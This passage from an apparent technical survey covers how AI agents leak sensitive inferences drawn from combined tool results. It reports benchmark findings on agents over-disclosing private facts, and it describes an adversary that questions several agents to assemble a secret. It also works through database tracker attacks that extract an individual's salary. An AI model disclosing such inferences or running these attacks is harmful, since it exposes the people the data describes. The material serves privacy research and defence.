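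Suppose the calendar entry is out of date, and the owners have since chosen someone in another department. The agent combines the sources and names the wrong woman. It doesn't know that she is leaving, because she isn't, and its belief has moved away from the truth. A policy that protects only the true answer would allow the message, yet a rumour that she is about to lose her job could still harm her. The owners' ceiling covers this case because it applies to every employee, not just the one leaving. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* starts with a ceiling of 0.15 on the probability of the actual secret. It also extends the check to every possible secret, but does so because a refusal could otherwise reveal the answer.

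### Limits on knowledge and limits on purpose

The accountant needs the employee's name to calculate her final pay. Once he has it, a limit on what he may know can't restrict him further, because he already assigns probability 1 to the correct name. The owners may still object if the agent uses the name to help him recruit her for another client. In that case, they want to restrict what the information is used for.

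The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives an account of such restrictions. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, so sharing is not in itself a loss of privacy. Tenants give landlords details of their finances, for example, while colleagues generally don't ask each other about their salaries. To judge a flow, one has to specify the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. Here the owners send an employee's dismissal date to an accountant, in confidence, so that he can settle her pay. Changing any of these five elements can make the flow inappropriate. The norms for what is appropriate depend on the purpose of the social context,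 such as healthcare or education.

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expresses parts of the theory in formal logic, with norms that can refer to past and future actions. Kafura's lecture slides on the model, *Contextual Integrity* (2009), describe its knowledge state as a record of who knows which attribute of whom. Each message adds its contents to the record. Software could easily keep such a record. But even with the calendar entry and the badge list in it, the record would not contain the name unless somebody had supplied a rule for combining them.

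Inference is difficult to handle under contextual integrity more generally. Sensible norms for room bookings and for building access may not cover what someone can infer by combining the two kinds of data. Nissenbaum asks whether norms for the original data are sufficient for the data inferred from it. She believes her theory can answer that question, and thinks raw signals such as mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates are the harder problem, because they appear to have no meaning for a norm to apply to.

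An agent can also exceed its purpose without telling the recipient anything recognisable as a secret. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, a scheduling assistant is allowed to disclose whether its user is free but not why she is busy. Suppose it avoids offering the hour before her confidential job interview. The recipient sees an ordinary list of free times and can't infer the interview from it without knowing the assistant's habits. The interview has still influenced the list, which the purpose does not allow, but this can be detected only by comparing the run with others.

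Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that work on language models often invokes contextual integrity without applying its basic tenets, which can lead to flawed designs. For instance, a filter that only recognises sensitive types of data doesn't check who receives the data or under what conditions. A limit on knowledge is enough for most of the company's staff, who have no legitimate use for the name before the announcement. The accountant also needs a limit on purpose, which is harder to check because the software usually has to rely on the purpose claimed by the user or the agent, as with the reason code for a refund.

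## Measurements of agents combining what their tools return

The agent in the dismissal example could work out the employee's name from two sources that were harmless on their own. Intelligence analysts call this the mosaic effect, because unclassified pieces can combine into a classified whole. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences posted in December 2025 and have since revised, applies the idea to agents that combine the results of several tools. It presents TOP-Bench, a set of 1,000 test cases that measure how often agents disclose what the combined results reveal.

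In the paper's opening example, a user asks an assistant to process a weekly expense report. The assistant reads the user's bank statement, calendar, contacts and search history. It finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor, and a search for "non-compete validity". It concludes that the user may be planning to join the competitor and mentions this in the report, which goes to the user's manager. Nobody had tampered with the tools or the prompt. Narrower permissions might have prevented this disclosure, since an expense report arguably doesn't need the search history, and without it the lunch has many innocent explanations. The test cases, however, are designed so that narrower permissions cannot solve the problem.

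### How TOP-Bench works

A valid case meets three conditions:

1. The conclusion is sensitive, for example a health condition or a legal problem.
2. No single tool result supports the conclusion.
3. Some combination of two or more results does support it.

The developers used language models to draft the material for each case. They started with a sensitive conclusion from a library based on privacy laws and policies, and split it into two to five fragments. They put each fragment in a different tool's result, along with something the user's task would need, and added tools with irrelevant results for a total of six tools. They wrote the user's request last, so that it needs every result containing a fragment but does not ask for the conclusion. An agent denied permission to use any tool that returns a fragment could not finish the task. To pass, an agent has to read all the fragments and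 leave the conclusion out of its answer.

The test replays stored results instead of running live tools. In the first stage, the model receives the request and the six tool descriptions, and chooses which tools to use. In the second, it receives the stored results of those tools and writes its answer. Two models that choose the same tools therefore receive the same text. A judge model decides whether the answer completes the task and whether it states or clearly implies the conclusion, which counts as a leak. Another model reviews both decisions.

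With reasoning switched off, the six models tested completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and leaked the conclusion in 88.6% of cases. The paper combines the two figures in a harmonic mean:

```
C = share of tasks completed         = 0.980
N = share of answers without a leak  = 1 - 0.886 = 0.114

score = 2 x C x N / (C + N)
      = 2 x 0.980 x 0.114 / 1.094
      = 0.204, or 20.4 out of 100
```

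An ordinary average of the same two figures would be 54.7. The harmonic mean is much closer to the lower figure, so a model cannot score well by completing every task while leaking every secret, or by refusing everything.

GPT-5.4 leaked least often, in 86.4% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro most often, in 90.6%. All six models leaked in 730 of the 1,000 cases, and only 20 cases had no leak from any model. Switching models would have helped much less here than in the calendar experiment, where one of the two models never over-disclosed.

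Leakage rose from 78.7% when the conclusion needed two results to 93.4% when it needed five. The task has already led the model to collect all the pieces, so a longer chain of inference may not be safer, and an answer that covers five results may have more places to reveal the connection. The researchers did not test an explanation for the pattern, but they did test whether the format caused the leakage. Leakage was 85.5% when they removed the irrelevant tools, and the same when the model called tools one at a time. It was 82.3% in the third of cases where the wording of the evidence and the conclusion overlapped least.

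### Reasoning, prompts and training

The researchers also ran four of the models with reasoning switched on, so that they wrote out their thinking before answering. Leakage fell from 89.4% to 81.4%, and the combined score rose from 19.1 to 31.2. The written reasoning contained the conclusion in 82.4% of cases. In 440 of the 4,000 runs, the conclusion appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, which is a leak if anyone else can read the reasoning. In another 402 runs it appeared only in the answer, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed about one in eight of the leaking answers.

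The researchers then tried three instructions, which told the model either to report only what the task needed, to keep to the recipient, purpose and context, or to follow privacy law and policy. With reasoning off, these raised the score by about 3.4 points on average, and leakage never fell below 86.7%. With reasoning on, the gains were between 10.7 and 14.5 points. The instruction to report only what the task needed did best, with leakage at 69.8%, though the share of tasks completed fell from 97.9% to 94.2%.

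The most likely reason that prompts helped so little is that they did not name the conclusion, so the model had to identify it before it could withhold it. Every fragment came with something the task needed, so the model couldn't comply just by ignoring a tool. It had to infer what the details implied together, then phrase the answer to avoid implying it. Without reasoning, it had to do this while writing the answer. The larger gains with reasoning fit this explanation but don't prove it. The paper also suggests that training contributes by rewarding complete and helpful answers, since an answer that connects the pieces seems more complete.

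For TOP-Align, the paper's own remedy, the researchers first trained Qwen3-32B on 1,500 examples of answers that complete the task without revealing the conclusion. They then used 1,800 pairs of answers to train it to prefer a safe answer to one that leaks, gives unnecessary detail or refuses a task it could safely do. On a separate set of 500 cases, leakage fell from 78.4% to 64.8% and the score rose by 16.2 points, from 35.5 to 51.7, compared with an average gain of 5.0 points from the three prompts. Completion fell only from 98.8% to 97.4%, so the model had not simply learned to refuse.

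The trained model still leaked in nearly two thirds of cases. The same procedure produced the test cases and the cases behind the training data, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with how these puzzles work. The comparison with prompting also had reasoning turned off, which is when prompts do worst, so it doesn't show that the trained model would beat a well-prompted one that reasons first.

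### What the leakage rate measures

The 88.6% rate applies only to cases designed to make a leak possible. The developers say it does not estimate how often such leaks happen in deployed systems. The benchmark cannot show whether a user's ordinary requests would require the agent to read every piece of a secret rarely or every day.

Some of the cases are also quite artificial. In one that the paper sets out in full, someone asks for a note confirming that two records belong to the same support workflow. One tool result shows that a coded marker is present. Another gives the code's meaning, with an instruction not to copy it into the note. Together they support the conclusion that a person has "packet addressing signals in a network communication trace". GPT-5.4 only confirmed the match. Qwen3-32B also mentioned what the code meant, which the judges counted as a leak. Many readers would not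 think this conclusion very private, since reaching it is closer to looking up an abbreviation than to discovering a colleague's job search. The first result also includes the hint "packet endpoint route marker", so it is debatable whether that result reveals nothing by itself. Another case uses a similar code for a person's history in custody and in court, which is plainly more serious to disclose.

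Language models helped write the cases and graded the answers, and GPT-5.5 did some of both. Human reviewers checked 30% of the benchmark. They agreed with the model judge on 94% of decisions about whether a case was valid and 90.3% of decisions about completion and leakage. Because they disagreed with roughly one grade in ten, differences of a few points between models mean little, but the 88.6% rate would still be high after correcting for errors on that scale.

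### Is it harmful to tell users about themselves?

The leakage judge is given only the sensitive conclusion and the model's answer. It isn't told who will receive the answer, so it treats telling the user about her own job search the same as telling her manager about it.

On either definition of knowledge, reminding a person of something she already knows reveals nothing to her. Contextual integrity supports a similar view because, as Lahjouji and Colaco note, it does not judge a disclosure only by whether the information was secret. Medical norms, for example, require a doctor to tell a patient her diagnosis. By this standard, some of what TOP-Bench counts as leakage may not violate anyone's privacy.

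But the user may not already know. Suppose an assistant rearranging a user's appointments infers from a pharmacy receipt and a series of cancelled classes that she may have a serious illness, and tells her so. She didn't ask, and if the inference is wrong, it has frightened her needlessly. This harms her even though no secret has been disclosed. However, a rule against all unrequested inferences would also prevent much useful help. For example, most people would want to be told if an assistant combined records from two doctors and found that their medicines interact dangerously, though this is also a sensitive inference.

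A more practical worry is that other people may see the answer. The user may forward it or read it on a shared screen, and the agent may save it to a memory that other people's sessions can use. An agent writing for other people should therefore leave out inferences the task doesn't need. When it answers the user privately, the same inference is usually harmless and sometimes valuable. TOP-Bench doesn't separate these situations, so its leakage rate doesn't measure how many of the answers would have hurt anyone.

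### Disclosure to particular tools

*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents send private facts only to the tools permitted to receive them. Each of its 2,150 cases includes a table of which tools may receive which facts. In a clinic, for instance, the registration and prescription tools may receive a patient's symptoms, and the payment tool may receive the last digits of a card. Nine agents worked through the cases using mock business systems that recorded everything each tool received. The evaluators then checked these records against the tables, which the agents had not seen.

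On the 1,150 cases that Hu and colleagues wrote themselves, the agents scored 92% to 98% for completing the task. They also made 16.5% to 28.6% of the disclosures that the tables forbade and their tool calls made possible. On 1,000 cases adapted from existing benchmarks, the disclosure rate was 10.2% to 18.8%.

In most of these failures, the agent reads a fact for a legitimate purpose and copies it into a later call whose recipient doesn't need it, without inferring anything. Support tickets had the highest failure rate, with 51.4% of the forbidden disclosures occurring anyway, followed by handoffs to other teams at 34.8%. More than 80% of the non-empty free-text fields (messages, descriptions and work notes) contained at least one fact the recipient should not have had. A gateway that inspected only structured fields, such as the amount or the account number, would have missed these disclosures.

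In one run, GPT-5.5 had to deal with a secret key that a developer had exposed in a code repository. It replaced the key and fixed the fault, then included the key, the production database's address and details of the vulnerability in its handoff to the engineering team. The engineers needed to know only that the key had been replaced, what risk remained and who was responsible. The agent used only tools it was supposed to use.

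The disclosure rates depend on how strict the tables are. When it was unclear whether a tool needed a fact, the annotators allowed only the minimum. In the sample table for a clinic, the team taking over a case may not receive the patient's name, which a real clinic might consider essential. Two people independently relabelled a sample of the permissions and agreed on 93.1% of them, so the rules were at least fairly clear. Hu and colleagues warn that their results do not measure how often incidents occur in production.

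Because the tables list facts, they can catch an agent that sends a diagnosis to the payment system, but not one that sends it several permitted facts from which someone could infer the diagnosis. Contextual integrity's record of who knows what has the same limitation.

### An adversary who questions several agents

TOP-Bench and ToolPrivacyBench both involve a single agent and no attacker. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests an adversary that questions several agents that each hold different information. For example, one agent holds customers' names, another holds purchases listed by customer number, and a third holds insurance claims. The adversary learns that a customer named John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and that his claims show no diagnosed heart condition. It infers that he is monitoring himself for a possible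 heart problem.

Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios in which reaching a conclusion, whether sensitive or benign, required answers from several agents. They gave the adversary, Qwen3-32B, a correct plan of what to ask. The test is therefore close to a worst case for the agents, because the adversary never fails for lack of a strategy.

The two main defences tested were "theory of mind" and consensus. In the theory of mind defence, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and is trying to find out, and refuses if its answer would complete a sensitive inference. In the consensus defence, the agents share their histories of questions and answers and vote on each new request, which is refused if any agent votes to block it. The baseline agents reasoned step by step about each question but had no information about earlier questions or sensitive combinations.

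| Agents' model | Defence | Sensitive conclusions protected | Benign conclusions reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Baseline | 31.1% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Theory of mind | 88.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Consensus | 86.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | Baseline | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | Theory of mind | 96.6% | 52.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | Consensus | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | Baseline | 70.5% | 63.6% |
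| GPT-5 | Theory of mind | 94.2% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5 | Consensus | 88.0% | 66.3% |

With Qwen3-32B and Gemini-2.5-pro, the baseline agents let the adversary reach about two thirds of the sensitive conclusions and failed about a third of the legitimate inquiries. Theory of mind stopped most of the attacks but lowered success on legitimate inquiries by about 12 or 13 percentage points. Consensus stopped slightly fewer attacks, without a comparable drop in success.

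The advantage of consensus seems to come more from sharing histories than from voting. An agent that knows what the questioner has already obtained elsewhere has less need to refuse on suspicion. In a further test, a single agent voted several times on each request without seeing what the others had disclosed. With Qwen3-32B, this protected 97.1% of the sensitive conclusions but let through only 57.4% of the benign ones, compared with 70.2% for consensus. With GPT-5, the difference in benign conclusions let through almost disappeared (65.6% compared with 66.3%).

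Agents using either defence received a list of the sensitive combinations, so somebody had to know in advance which facts must not come together. A real organisation might not have done that work. The list alone was not enough for the weaker models, since Qwen3-32B protected only 35.8% of the conclusions when it had neither defence. The defence that shares histories also shows each agent the others' answers, which partly undoes the separation if a company keeps its insurance and sales agents apart for good reason. Agents from different companies would probably not share their histories at all.

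The scenarios were synthetic, and the same model, Qwen3-32B, served as the judge, the adversary and one set of defenders. With 119 scenarios, differences of a few points between defences could be due to chance, but the gap between roughly 31% and 89% for Qwen3-32B is much too large to be.

### What records of tool calls reveal

The operators of an agent's tools can also combine what they see, even if the agent's final answer reveals nothing. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. A company that runs a tool sees the agent's requests to it, and a gateway's operator may see the requests to all the tools, but neither sees the user's conversation with the agent.

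Duan and colleagues invented 1,000 users, each with 17 attributes such as citizenship and religious belief. An agent carried out a task for every user in each of four areas (travel, health, shopping and career learning), making nearly 68,000 calls to real tools. Another language model then tried to guess the users' attributes from the records.

| What the guessing model saw | Attributes guessed correctly |
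|---|---|
| No records | 17.97% |
| Calls to one server | 24.24% |
| All calls in one task | 26.25% |
| All four tasks for one user, linked | 32.77% |

For a typical user, the number of attributes guessed correctly rose from about three out of 17 to four or five after one task, and to between five and six when the observer could link all four tasks. The increase is modest, but the attack is cheap. DeepSeek-V4-Flash processed all 4,000 task records for an estimated $46.49, a little over a cent each. It guessed citizenship correctly in 57.7% of cases and religious belief in 50.0%, though some of those guesses would have been right without any records.

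The arguments the agent wrote in its tool calls revealed more than the results the tools returned. An observer who saw only the tools' names and descriptions and the order of the calls guessed 14.5% of attributes correctly, worse than with no records at all. Adding the arguments raised this to 27.7%, and adding the results instead raised it to 24.5%. An operator could therefore filter every tool result and still leave the most revealing text in place. For example, a flight search that specifies a date and a kind of meal discloses information before the airline replies.

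The observer correctly guessed names, phone numbers, email addresses and government numbers in only 35 of 16,000 attempts. This is partly because the software that generated the tasks left personal identifiers out of them, whereas a real flight booking would include a name. The same software had access to each user's complete profile, which may have made the tasks more revealing than ordinary requests. Duan and colleagues suggest obscuring queries, exposing less of each call and keeping a user's sessions separate, but have not tested any of these measures.

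They used invented users because privacy law, consent requirements and data-handling rules make real records hard to collect and share. The same obstacles make it hard to measure how often deployed agents disclose information they have combined. Researchers would need records of what agents did for real people, and would also have to know what each person wanted to keep private. Lahjouji and Colaco report that even in testing, no benchmark yet runs an agent across databases, files, memory and tools under a single privacy policy.

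## How databases limit what can be inferred from permitted answers

Database researchers were already studying the payroll problem in the 1970s. In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning distinguish access controls, which determine who may read or write which data, from flow controls, which govern where values may go afterwards, and from inference controls, which stop people from working out confidential facts from a series of permitted answers.

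Inference control began with statistical databases, such as census returns or hospital records, which organisations use to publish facts about groups while trying not to expose individuals. *Secure Databases* (1979) explains that access control is unsuited to this because, even when it tracks where each piece of data came from, it keeps no history of the information users have already received.

### Trackers

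*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that a statistical database can almost never protect individuals' data by refusing totals that cover very few people. Its example is a table of 12 employees at an invented university, with each person's sex, department, position and salary. The database reports totals only for groups of two to ten people. Without the upper limit, anyone could subtract the total for 11 people from the total for all 12.

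Suppose a questioner knows that an employee named Dodd is the only woman who is a professor of computer science. He can't ask for the total pay of female computer science professors, because that group has one member. So he asks two questions that the rule permits:

```
all women                                        5 people   $90,000
all women except computer science professors     4 people   $75,000

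difference = Dodd's salary                                  $15,000
```

Raising the minimum group size to three or even four would not have protected Dodd, since the groups had five and four members. Counting the members of each group also confirms that she is the only person in one but not the other, which the attack requires. If the questioner knew only that she was a woman in computer science, he could work out only the combined pay of two people.

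The group of four is a tracker, a permitted group that lets someone calculate the figure for a forbidden one. This tracker works only for Dodd, but Denning and colleagues also found a general tracker, a single group that works for everybody in the table. The seven men are one. The questioner adds Dodd first to the men and then to the women:

```
everyone                      104,000 + 90,000            = 194,000
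men, plus Dodd                                            = 119,000
women, plus Dodd                                          =  90,000

Dodd's salary                 119,000 + 90,000 - 194,000  =  15,000
```

Dodd is in both of the enlarged groups and everyone else is in exactly one, so adding the two groups' totals and subtracting the overall total leaves her salary. The same calculation works for a target whose sex the questioner doesn't know. The only condition is that the tracker group and the rest of the database must each be at least twice the minimum group size. Two groups, one inside the other, can extend the attack to minimums as high as a third of the database.

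Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues cite Schlörer's result that, if each value in a category is equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups in a database can serve as trackers. A database whose records differ in many ways is more useful for statistics and more likely to contain a tracker. Denning and colleagues conclude that no database can offer both complete secrecy and exact figures for any group a user chooses.

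A database can make inference harder by giving approximate answers, either by adding random errors or by calculating each answer from a random sample of the records. Dorothy Denning wrote that sampling does not work well in small or medium databases whose records change often. She judged that most inference controls proposed by then were either easy to get around or impractical. The remedies below keep answers exact but make each decision depend on earlier ones.

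### The Chinese Wall

The simplest of these policies comes from finance. A market analyst who advises companies must not advise one of them while holding inside information about its competitor. Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned this into a rule for computers in 1989. All files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of companies that compete with each other form a conflict class. The system keeps a table of who has opened what, which is empty at the start, and applies this rule:

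```
allow   user to open a file
if      user has already opened a file about the same company
or      user has opened nothing about any of its competitors
```

Suppose the system holds files on one bank and two oil companies, A and B. A new analyst may open any of them. If she opens a file on Oil Company A, she may still open the bank's files but no longer those of Oil Company B. If she opens a file on B first, she loses access to A's files instead.

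Brewer and Nash compare this with the standard military model of the time, which checks a person's fixed clearance against the label on a file. A manager using that model could assign each analyst one oil company in advance, but then the analysts could not choose for themselves. Or he could clear everyone for both companies, but then nothing would stop an analyst from reading both companies' files. If an analyst fell ill and he wanted a colleague to take over her files, he could not tell from the clearances whether the colleague had already read a competitor's.

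The rule for reading does not stop information from passing indirectly between analysts. One analyst could copy information about Oil Company A into the bank's dataset, where a second analyst with access to the bank and Oil Company B could read it. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid a user to write to one company's dataset while able to read confidential files about another company. Kessler (1992) points out in *On the Chinese Wall Model* that under this rule a user can get write access to only one object, and only early in the life of the system. Kessler loosens the rule and adds further walls to stop the indirect flow.

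Walls also require more staff. A firm that advises five competing car makers needs at least five analysts to cover them. Five may still not be enough, because if all five happen to choose Oil Company A, none of them may open the files on Oil Company B.

The policy does not account for what the files imply. Both questions about Dodd concern the same dataset, so a wall would allow them. A wall blocks only combinations that someone has already listed as conflicts. The owners in the dismissal example could put the calendar entry and the badge list in one conflict class, but only after noticing that the two together identify the employee. Brewer and Nash do not address inference. They let analysts compare companies using a dataset of disguised information, and they assume that the disguise conceals the companies' identities.

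### Keeping a log of what the user can deduce

Controlled query evaluation, an approach that goes back to Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet, deals with inference directly. Biskup and Bonatti, in *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation*, bring its variants into one framework. The system keeps a log of everything it assumes the user knew at the start, together with every answer since. In outline, it handles a new yes-or-no question like this:

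1. Find the true answer.
2. Add it provisionally to the log.
3. Test whether the log now implies a secret.
4. If it doesn't, give the answer and keep it in the log. If it does, refuse or give a false answer, and record that instead.

Suppose a clinic wants to hide from its booking clerks that a patient named Ann has epilepsy, and the clerks know that a certain drug treats only epilepsy. A clerk asks whether Ann takes the drug. A filter that searched answers for diagnoses would pass a truthful "yes", since the answer doesn't mention epilepsy. The test in step 3 catches the inference because the log already contains the fact about the drug.

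A false answer avoids the suspicion that a refusal arouses, but it has to be consistent with the system's other answers and with what the user knows. Suppose a clerk knows that Ann has either epilepsy or migraine, and both are secret. If the system falsely denies the epilepsy, the clerk concludes that Ann has migraine. If it then denies the migraine too, the clerk knows that one of the answers was a lie. No lie is safe in this case, so the system has to refuse. Biskup and Bonatti cover lying, refusal and a combination of the two. False answers also carry a practical risk, because someone may act on them.

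The framework also separates two things a policy might hide. The clinic may want to hide a fact only when it is true, so that clerks may learn that a patient does not have epilepsy. Or it may want to hide whether a patient has epilepsy at all. The first policy is awkward to enforce by refusing to answer. If the system answers "no" for patients without epilepsy and refuses for the others, a clerk who understands the policy can read every refusal as "yes". How much the user knows about the policy therefore matters, and Biskup and Bonatti's variants differ on this point too.

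Step 3 requires a program that can work out what follows from the log. Tao, Slutzki and Honavar (2015), in *Secrecy-preserving Query Answering for Instance Checking in EL*, show that this can be done quickly in EL, a restricted logic for describing categories and the relations between them. Their algorithm confirms any fact that follows from the stored knowledge, unless the user could combine it with earlier answers to deduce a secret. Its running time is polynomial, so it grows at a manageable rate as the stored knowledge grows. Richer logics can take far longer, and nobody has a procedure that finds everything implied by a text in ordinary English.

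### Estimating what the observer believes

A log of this kind detects only when a secret can be inferred with certainty, so an observer could still become 99% sure of it. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* (2011) instead limits how sure an observer can become. It cites an estimate that postcode, birth date and gender together were enough to identify 63% of Americans in the 2000 census. A user might be happy to give an application any one of these but want to stop it from collecting all three.

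In the paper's example, a program answers questions about Bob, who was born on 27 September 1980. Bob doesn't want an advertiser to have more than a 20% chance of guessing his birthday, or more than a 5% chance of guessing the day and year together. The program keeps an estimate of what the advertiser believes. In the starting estimate, all 365 days are equally likely, and so are all birth years from 1956 to 1992.

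The advertiser first asks whether Bob's birthday falls in the seven days starting with day 260 of the year. Bob's is day 270, so the answer is no. That leaves 358 days, each with a probability of about 0.28%. The program gives the answer and updates its estimate.

The next day the advertiser asks the same question about the seven days starting with day 261. Bob's answer would again be no, which would leave 357 possible birthdays. But the new period includes only one day that the first answer didn't rule out, day 267, so a "yes" would reveal the birthday of a man born on that day. If the program refused to answer only for such men, the refusal would reveal it too. The program therefore refuses the question for everyone, including Bob, even though answering it would have done him no harm.

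A third question asks whether Bob reaches a round-number age this year, but the answer has a one in ten chance of being "yes" regardless of his age. After a "yes", the birth years 1961, 1971, 1981 and 1991 are each ten times as likely as the others. Even so, no combination of day and year has a probability above about 0.04%, so the program allows the question. A log that records only what is certain could not capture this change in probabilities, because a "yes" rules out no year.

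Calculating these probabilities exactly becomes slow as answers accumulate, and estimating them from random samples can understate what the observer knows. The paper's method keeps upper and lower bounds on the probabilities and bases each decision on the worst case, so any error leads it to refuse more than necessary. It often handled the examples in a few seconds. Mardziel, Magill and colleagues (2013) report in *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* that coarser bounds made the calculation much faster on their test questions, with little or no loss of precision. All of this work concerns short programs that calculate with numbers, such as a birth date or an age.

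### When a refusal gives the answer away

Bob's second question is an example of a general problem. Suppose three people's figures are 5, 7 and 9, and a questioner is allowed to learn facts about groups but not any individual's exact figure. He asks for the largest of the three and is told 9. He then asks for the largest of the first two.

The true answer is 7. Giving it would show that neither of the first two people has the 9, so the third must, and a careful system refuses. If one of the first two had the 9, the answer would be 9, which would not reveal anyone's figure, and the system would reply. The questioner can work out that he is refused only when the true answer is below 9, so he learns from the refusal that the third figure is 9.

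Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, describe offline auditing, which checks a list of already answered questions for breaches. It refuses no questions, so it can't leak information through refusals, but it finds a breach only after the answers have been released. Online auditing decides whether to release each answer beforehand, so its refusals can leak information.

The solution in Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, is to make every refusal predictable. An auditor is simulatable if the questioner could work out its decision in advance from the earlier questions, their answers and the new question. It must therefore decide without looking at the true answer to the new question. One way to do this has three steps:

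1. List every answer to the new question that is consistent with the earlier answers.
2. Check whether any of them would reveal a protected figure.
3. If one would, refuse, whatever the true answer is.

In the example, the largest of the first two figures could be any number up to 9, and an answer below 9 would reveal the third figure. The auditor therefore refuses to answer, and would do so even if the first person had the 9. The questioner could have predicted the refusal, so he learns nothing from it.

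The simulatable auditor also withholds harmless answers. If each of the three people is equally likely to have the largest figure, and no two figures are the same, the true answer is 9 in two cases out of three. A careless auditor would have given that answer safely. The simulatable auditor always refuses, so in this example two thirds of its refusals withhold a harmless answer only to avoid revealing when the answer would be harmful.

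With totals, an auditor can avoid this drawback. Whether two totals reveal Dodd's salary depends on who is in the groups, not on what they earn. Once the total for the five women has been released, the auditor can tell without adding up any salaries that the total for the four women other than Dodd would reveal hers. It would refuse whatever the salaries were, so the refusal reveals nothing about them. More generally, an auditor can treat each total as an equation and refuse any that would let someone solve for a single unknown, which also stops general trackers. This argument assumes that a salary could be any number. If the questioner knows the lowest possible salary, he can infer from a group total close to the lowest possible total that everyone in the group earns little.

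Answering one question can also prevent the database from answering a later one. If it has already given the total for all five people, it can't give the total for the four women, because subtracting one from the other would reveal the fifth person's figure. Either total is harmless alone. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes a different approach to refusals, in which the database calculates everything each refusal reveals and takes this into account, along with its earlier answers, when it checks the next question.

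### What the remedies assume

Each method depends on conditions that a statistical database can often meet.

| Method | Changes in the data | What a program must understand | Knowledge from elsewhere | Users who share answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Wall | Tolerated, if files keep the right company label | Only the labels | Ignored | Not covered |
| Controlled query evaluation | Can make the log wrong | Everything the log implies | Must be in the log from the start | Not covered, unless they share a log |
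| Belief thresholds | Can make the estimate wrong | How likely each answer is for each possible secret | Needs a probability for every possibility | Not covered, unless they share an estimate |
| Simulatable auditing | Can make old answers misleading | Every possible answer and what it would reveal | Must be included with the earlier answers | Not covered, unless they share a history |

An agent that reads emails, documents and web pages breaks most of these conditions.

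Denning and colleagues assume that nobody adds, changes or deletes a record during an attack. A change can spoil a tracker. For example, if a sixth woman joined between the two questions about Dodd, the difference between the answers would no longer be one person's salary. A change can also create a breach that an auditor of a fixed database would not look for. When the data stay the same, repeating a question reveals nothing new, so an auditor can safely approve it. But the September and October payroll reports answer the same question, and together they reveal a salary because somebody left in between. An auditor could handle this by dating each answer and tracking who was in the team at the time. However, it would need a record of every change, and an agent's sources belong to many people, who edit them without telling anyone.

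Free text causes more trouble than change does. When someone asks a database for a total, the auditor knows the answer will be a number and what that number will mean. When an agent searches a mailbox for messages about a supplier, it may get back a price or news of a colleague's resignation, and nobody can list the possible results beforehand. A simulatable auditor that refused whenever some possible result would reveal a secret would have to refuse almost every search. If it read the results before deciding, its refusals could again reveal secrets, at least to anyone who learned of the refusals.

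Controlled query evaluation would require translating each message into statements that a program can reason with. A language model could attempt this, but the log would lack any fact the model missed, so the system would underestimate what the reader can deduce. The Chinese Wall is easier to apply because it needs only the label on a file. But the label shows only where text is kept, and an email in the bank's folder may quote an oil company's plans.

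A questioner's prior knowledge is a problem even for databases. Suppose the advertiser has seen a photograph of Bob's birthday party and knows that it took place between 24 and 30 September. He asks whether Bob was born on or after 27 September. The program has no record of the photograph, so it calculates that a "yes", the more revealing answer, would leave 96 possible days, each with a probability of about 1%. For the advertiser, a "yes" leaves four days at 25% each, above Bob's limit of 20%. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* acknowledges the danger of wrongly modelling what a questioner knows. Brewer and Nash avoid the problem by counting only what a user has opened on the system itself. For an agent, the uncounted knowledge includes what the model learned in training and what the recipient already knows.

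Differential privacy, a well-known method, needs no model of prior knowledge. It adds enough random error to each result that the result is roughly the same whether or not any one person's record is in the database. According to the 2011 paper, this avoids the danger of a wrong model and gives some assurance against collusion, but when the questions are about one individual, the error is so large that the results are often useless. Much of what people ask an agent is of this kind. For example, someone who asks when her meeting starts can't use an answer that is wrong by a random number of hours.

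Collusion defeats any method that keeps a separate record for each user. If one colleague asks for the total for five women and another asks for the total for four of them, neither record contains a breach, but together they can work out the fifth woman's figure. Sharing one record between them prevents this, but each person's questions then limit what the others may ask. Brewer and Nash warn against a related mistake, keeping a separate record for each program, because a user could then open two competitors' files through two programs. They insist that the record must belong to the human user. An operator who starts an empty record for every run of an agent would make the same mistake.

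*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a narrative review of 89 sources covering work up to mid-2026, identifies limits on aggregation and the enforcement of rules while an agent is running as the two main unresolved gaps in authorising agents. It treats the underlying security principles as long established and attributes the difficulty to agents that act for several parties, discover tools as they go and take in untrusted text. The review also separates the record of who delegated authority to whom from the record of where information came from and where it can flow, and places aggregation in the second. An auditor that knew only whose permissions an agent was using would lack the history that every method in this section depends on. The review found no adequate mechanism in the work it surveyed, but it does not show that none is possible.

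Some agents still meet the old conditions. If the finance agent can reach salaries only through a tool that returns team totals, the tool is a statistical database and the agent is another user querying it. An auditor inside the tool can keep the equations, track who joins or leaves, and refuse the October report as it would refuse the second question about Dodd. It would have to keep a single record covering everyone who might receive the reports, and it could not control what the agent learned about salaries from other sources.

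## Following data through a run with labels and history

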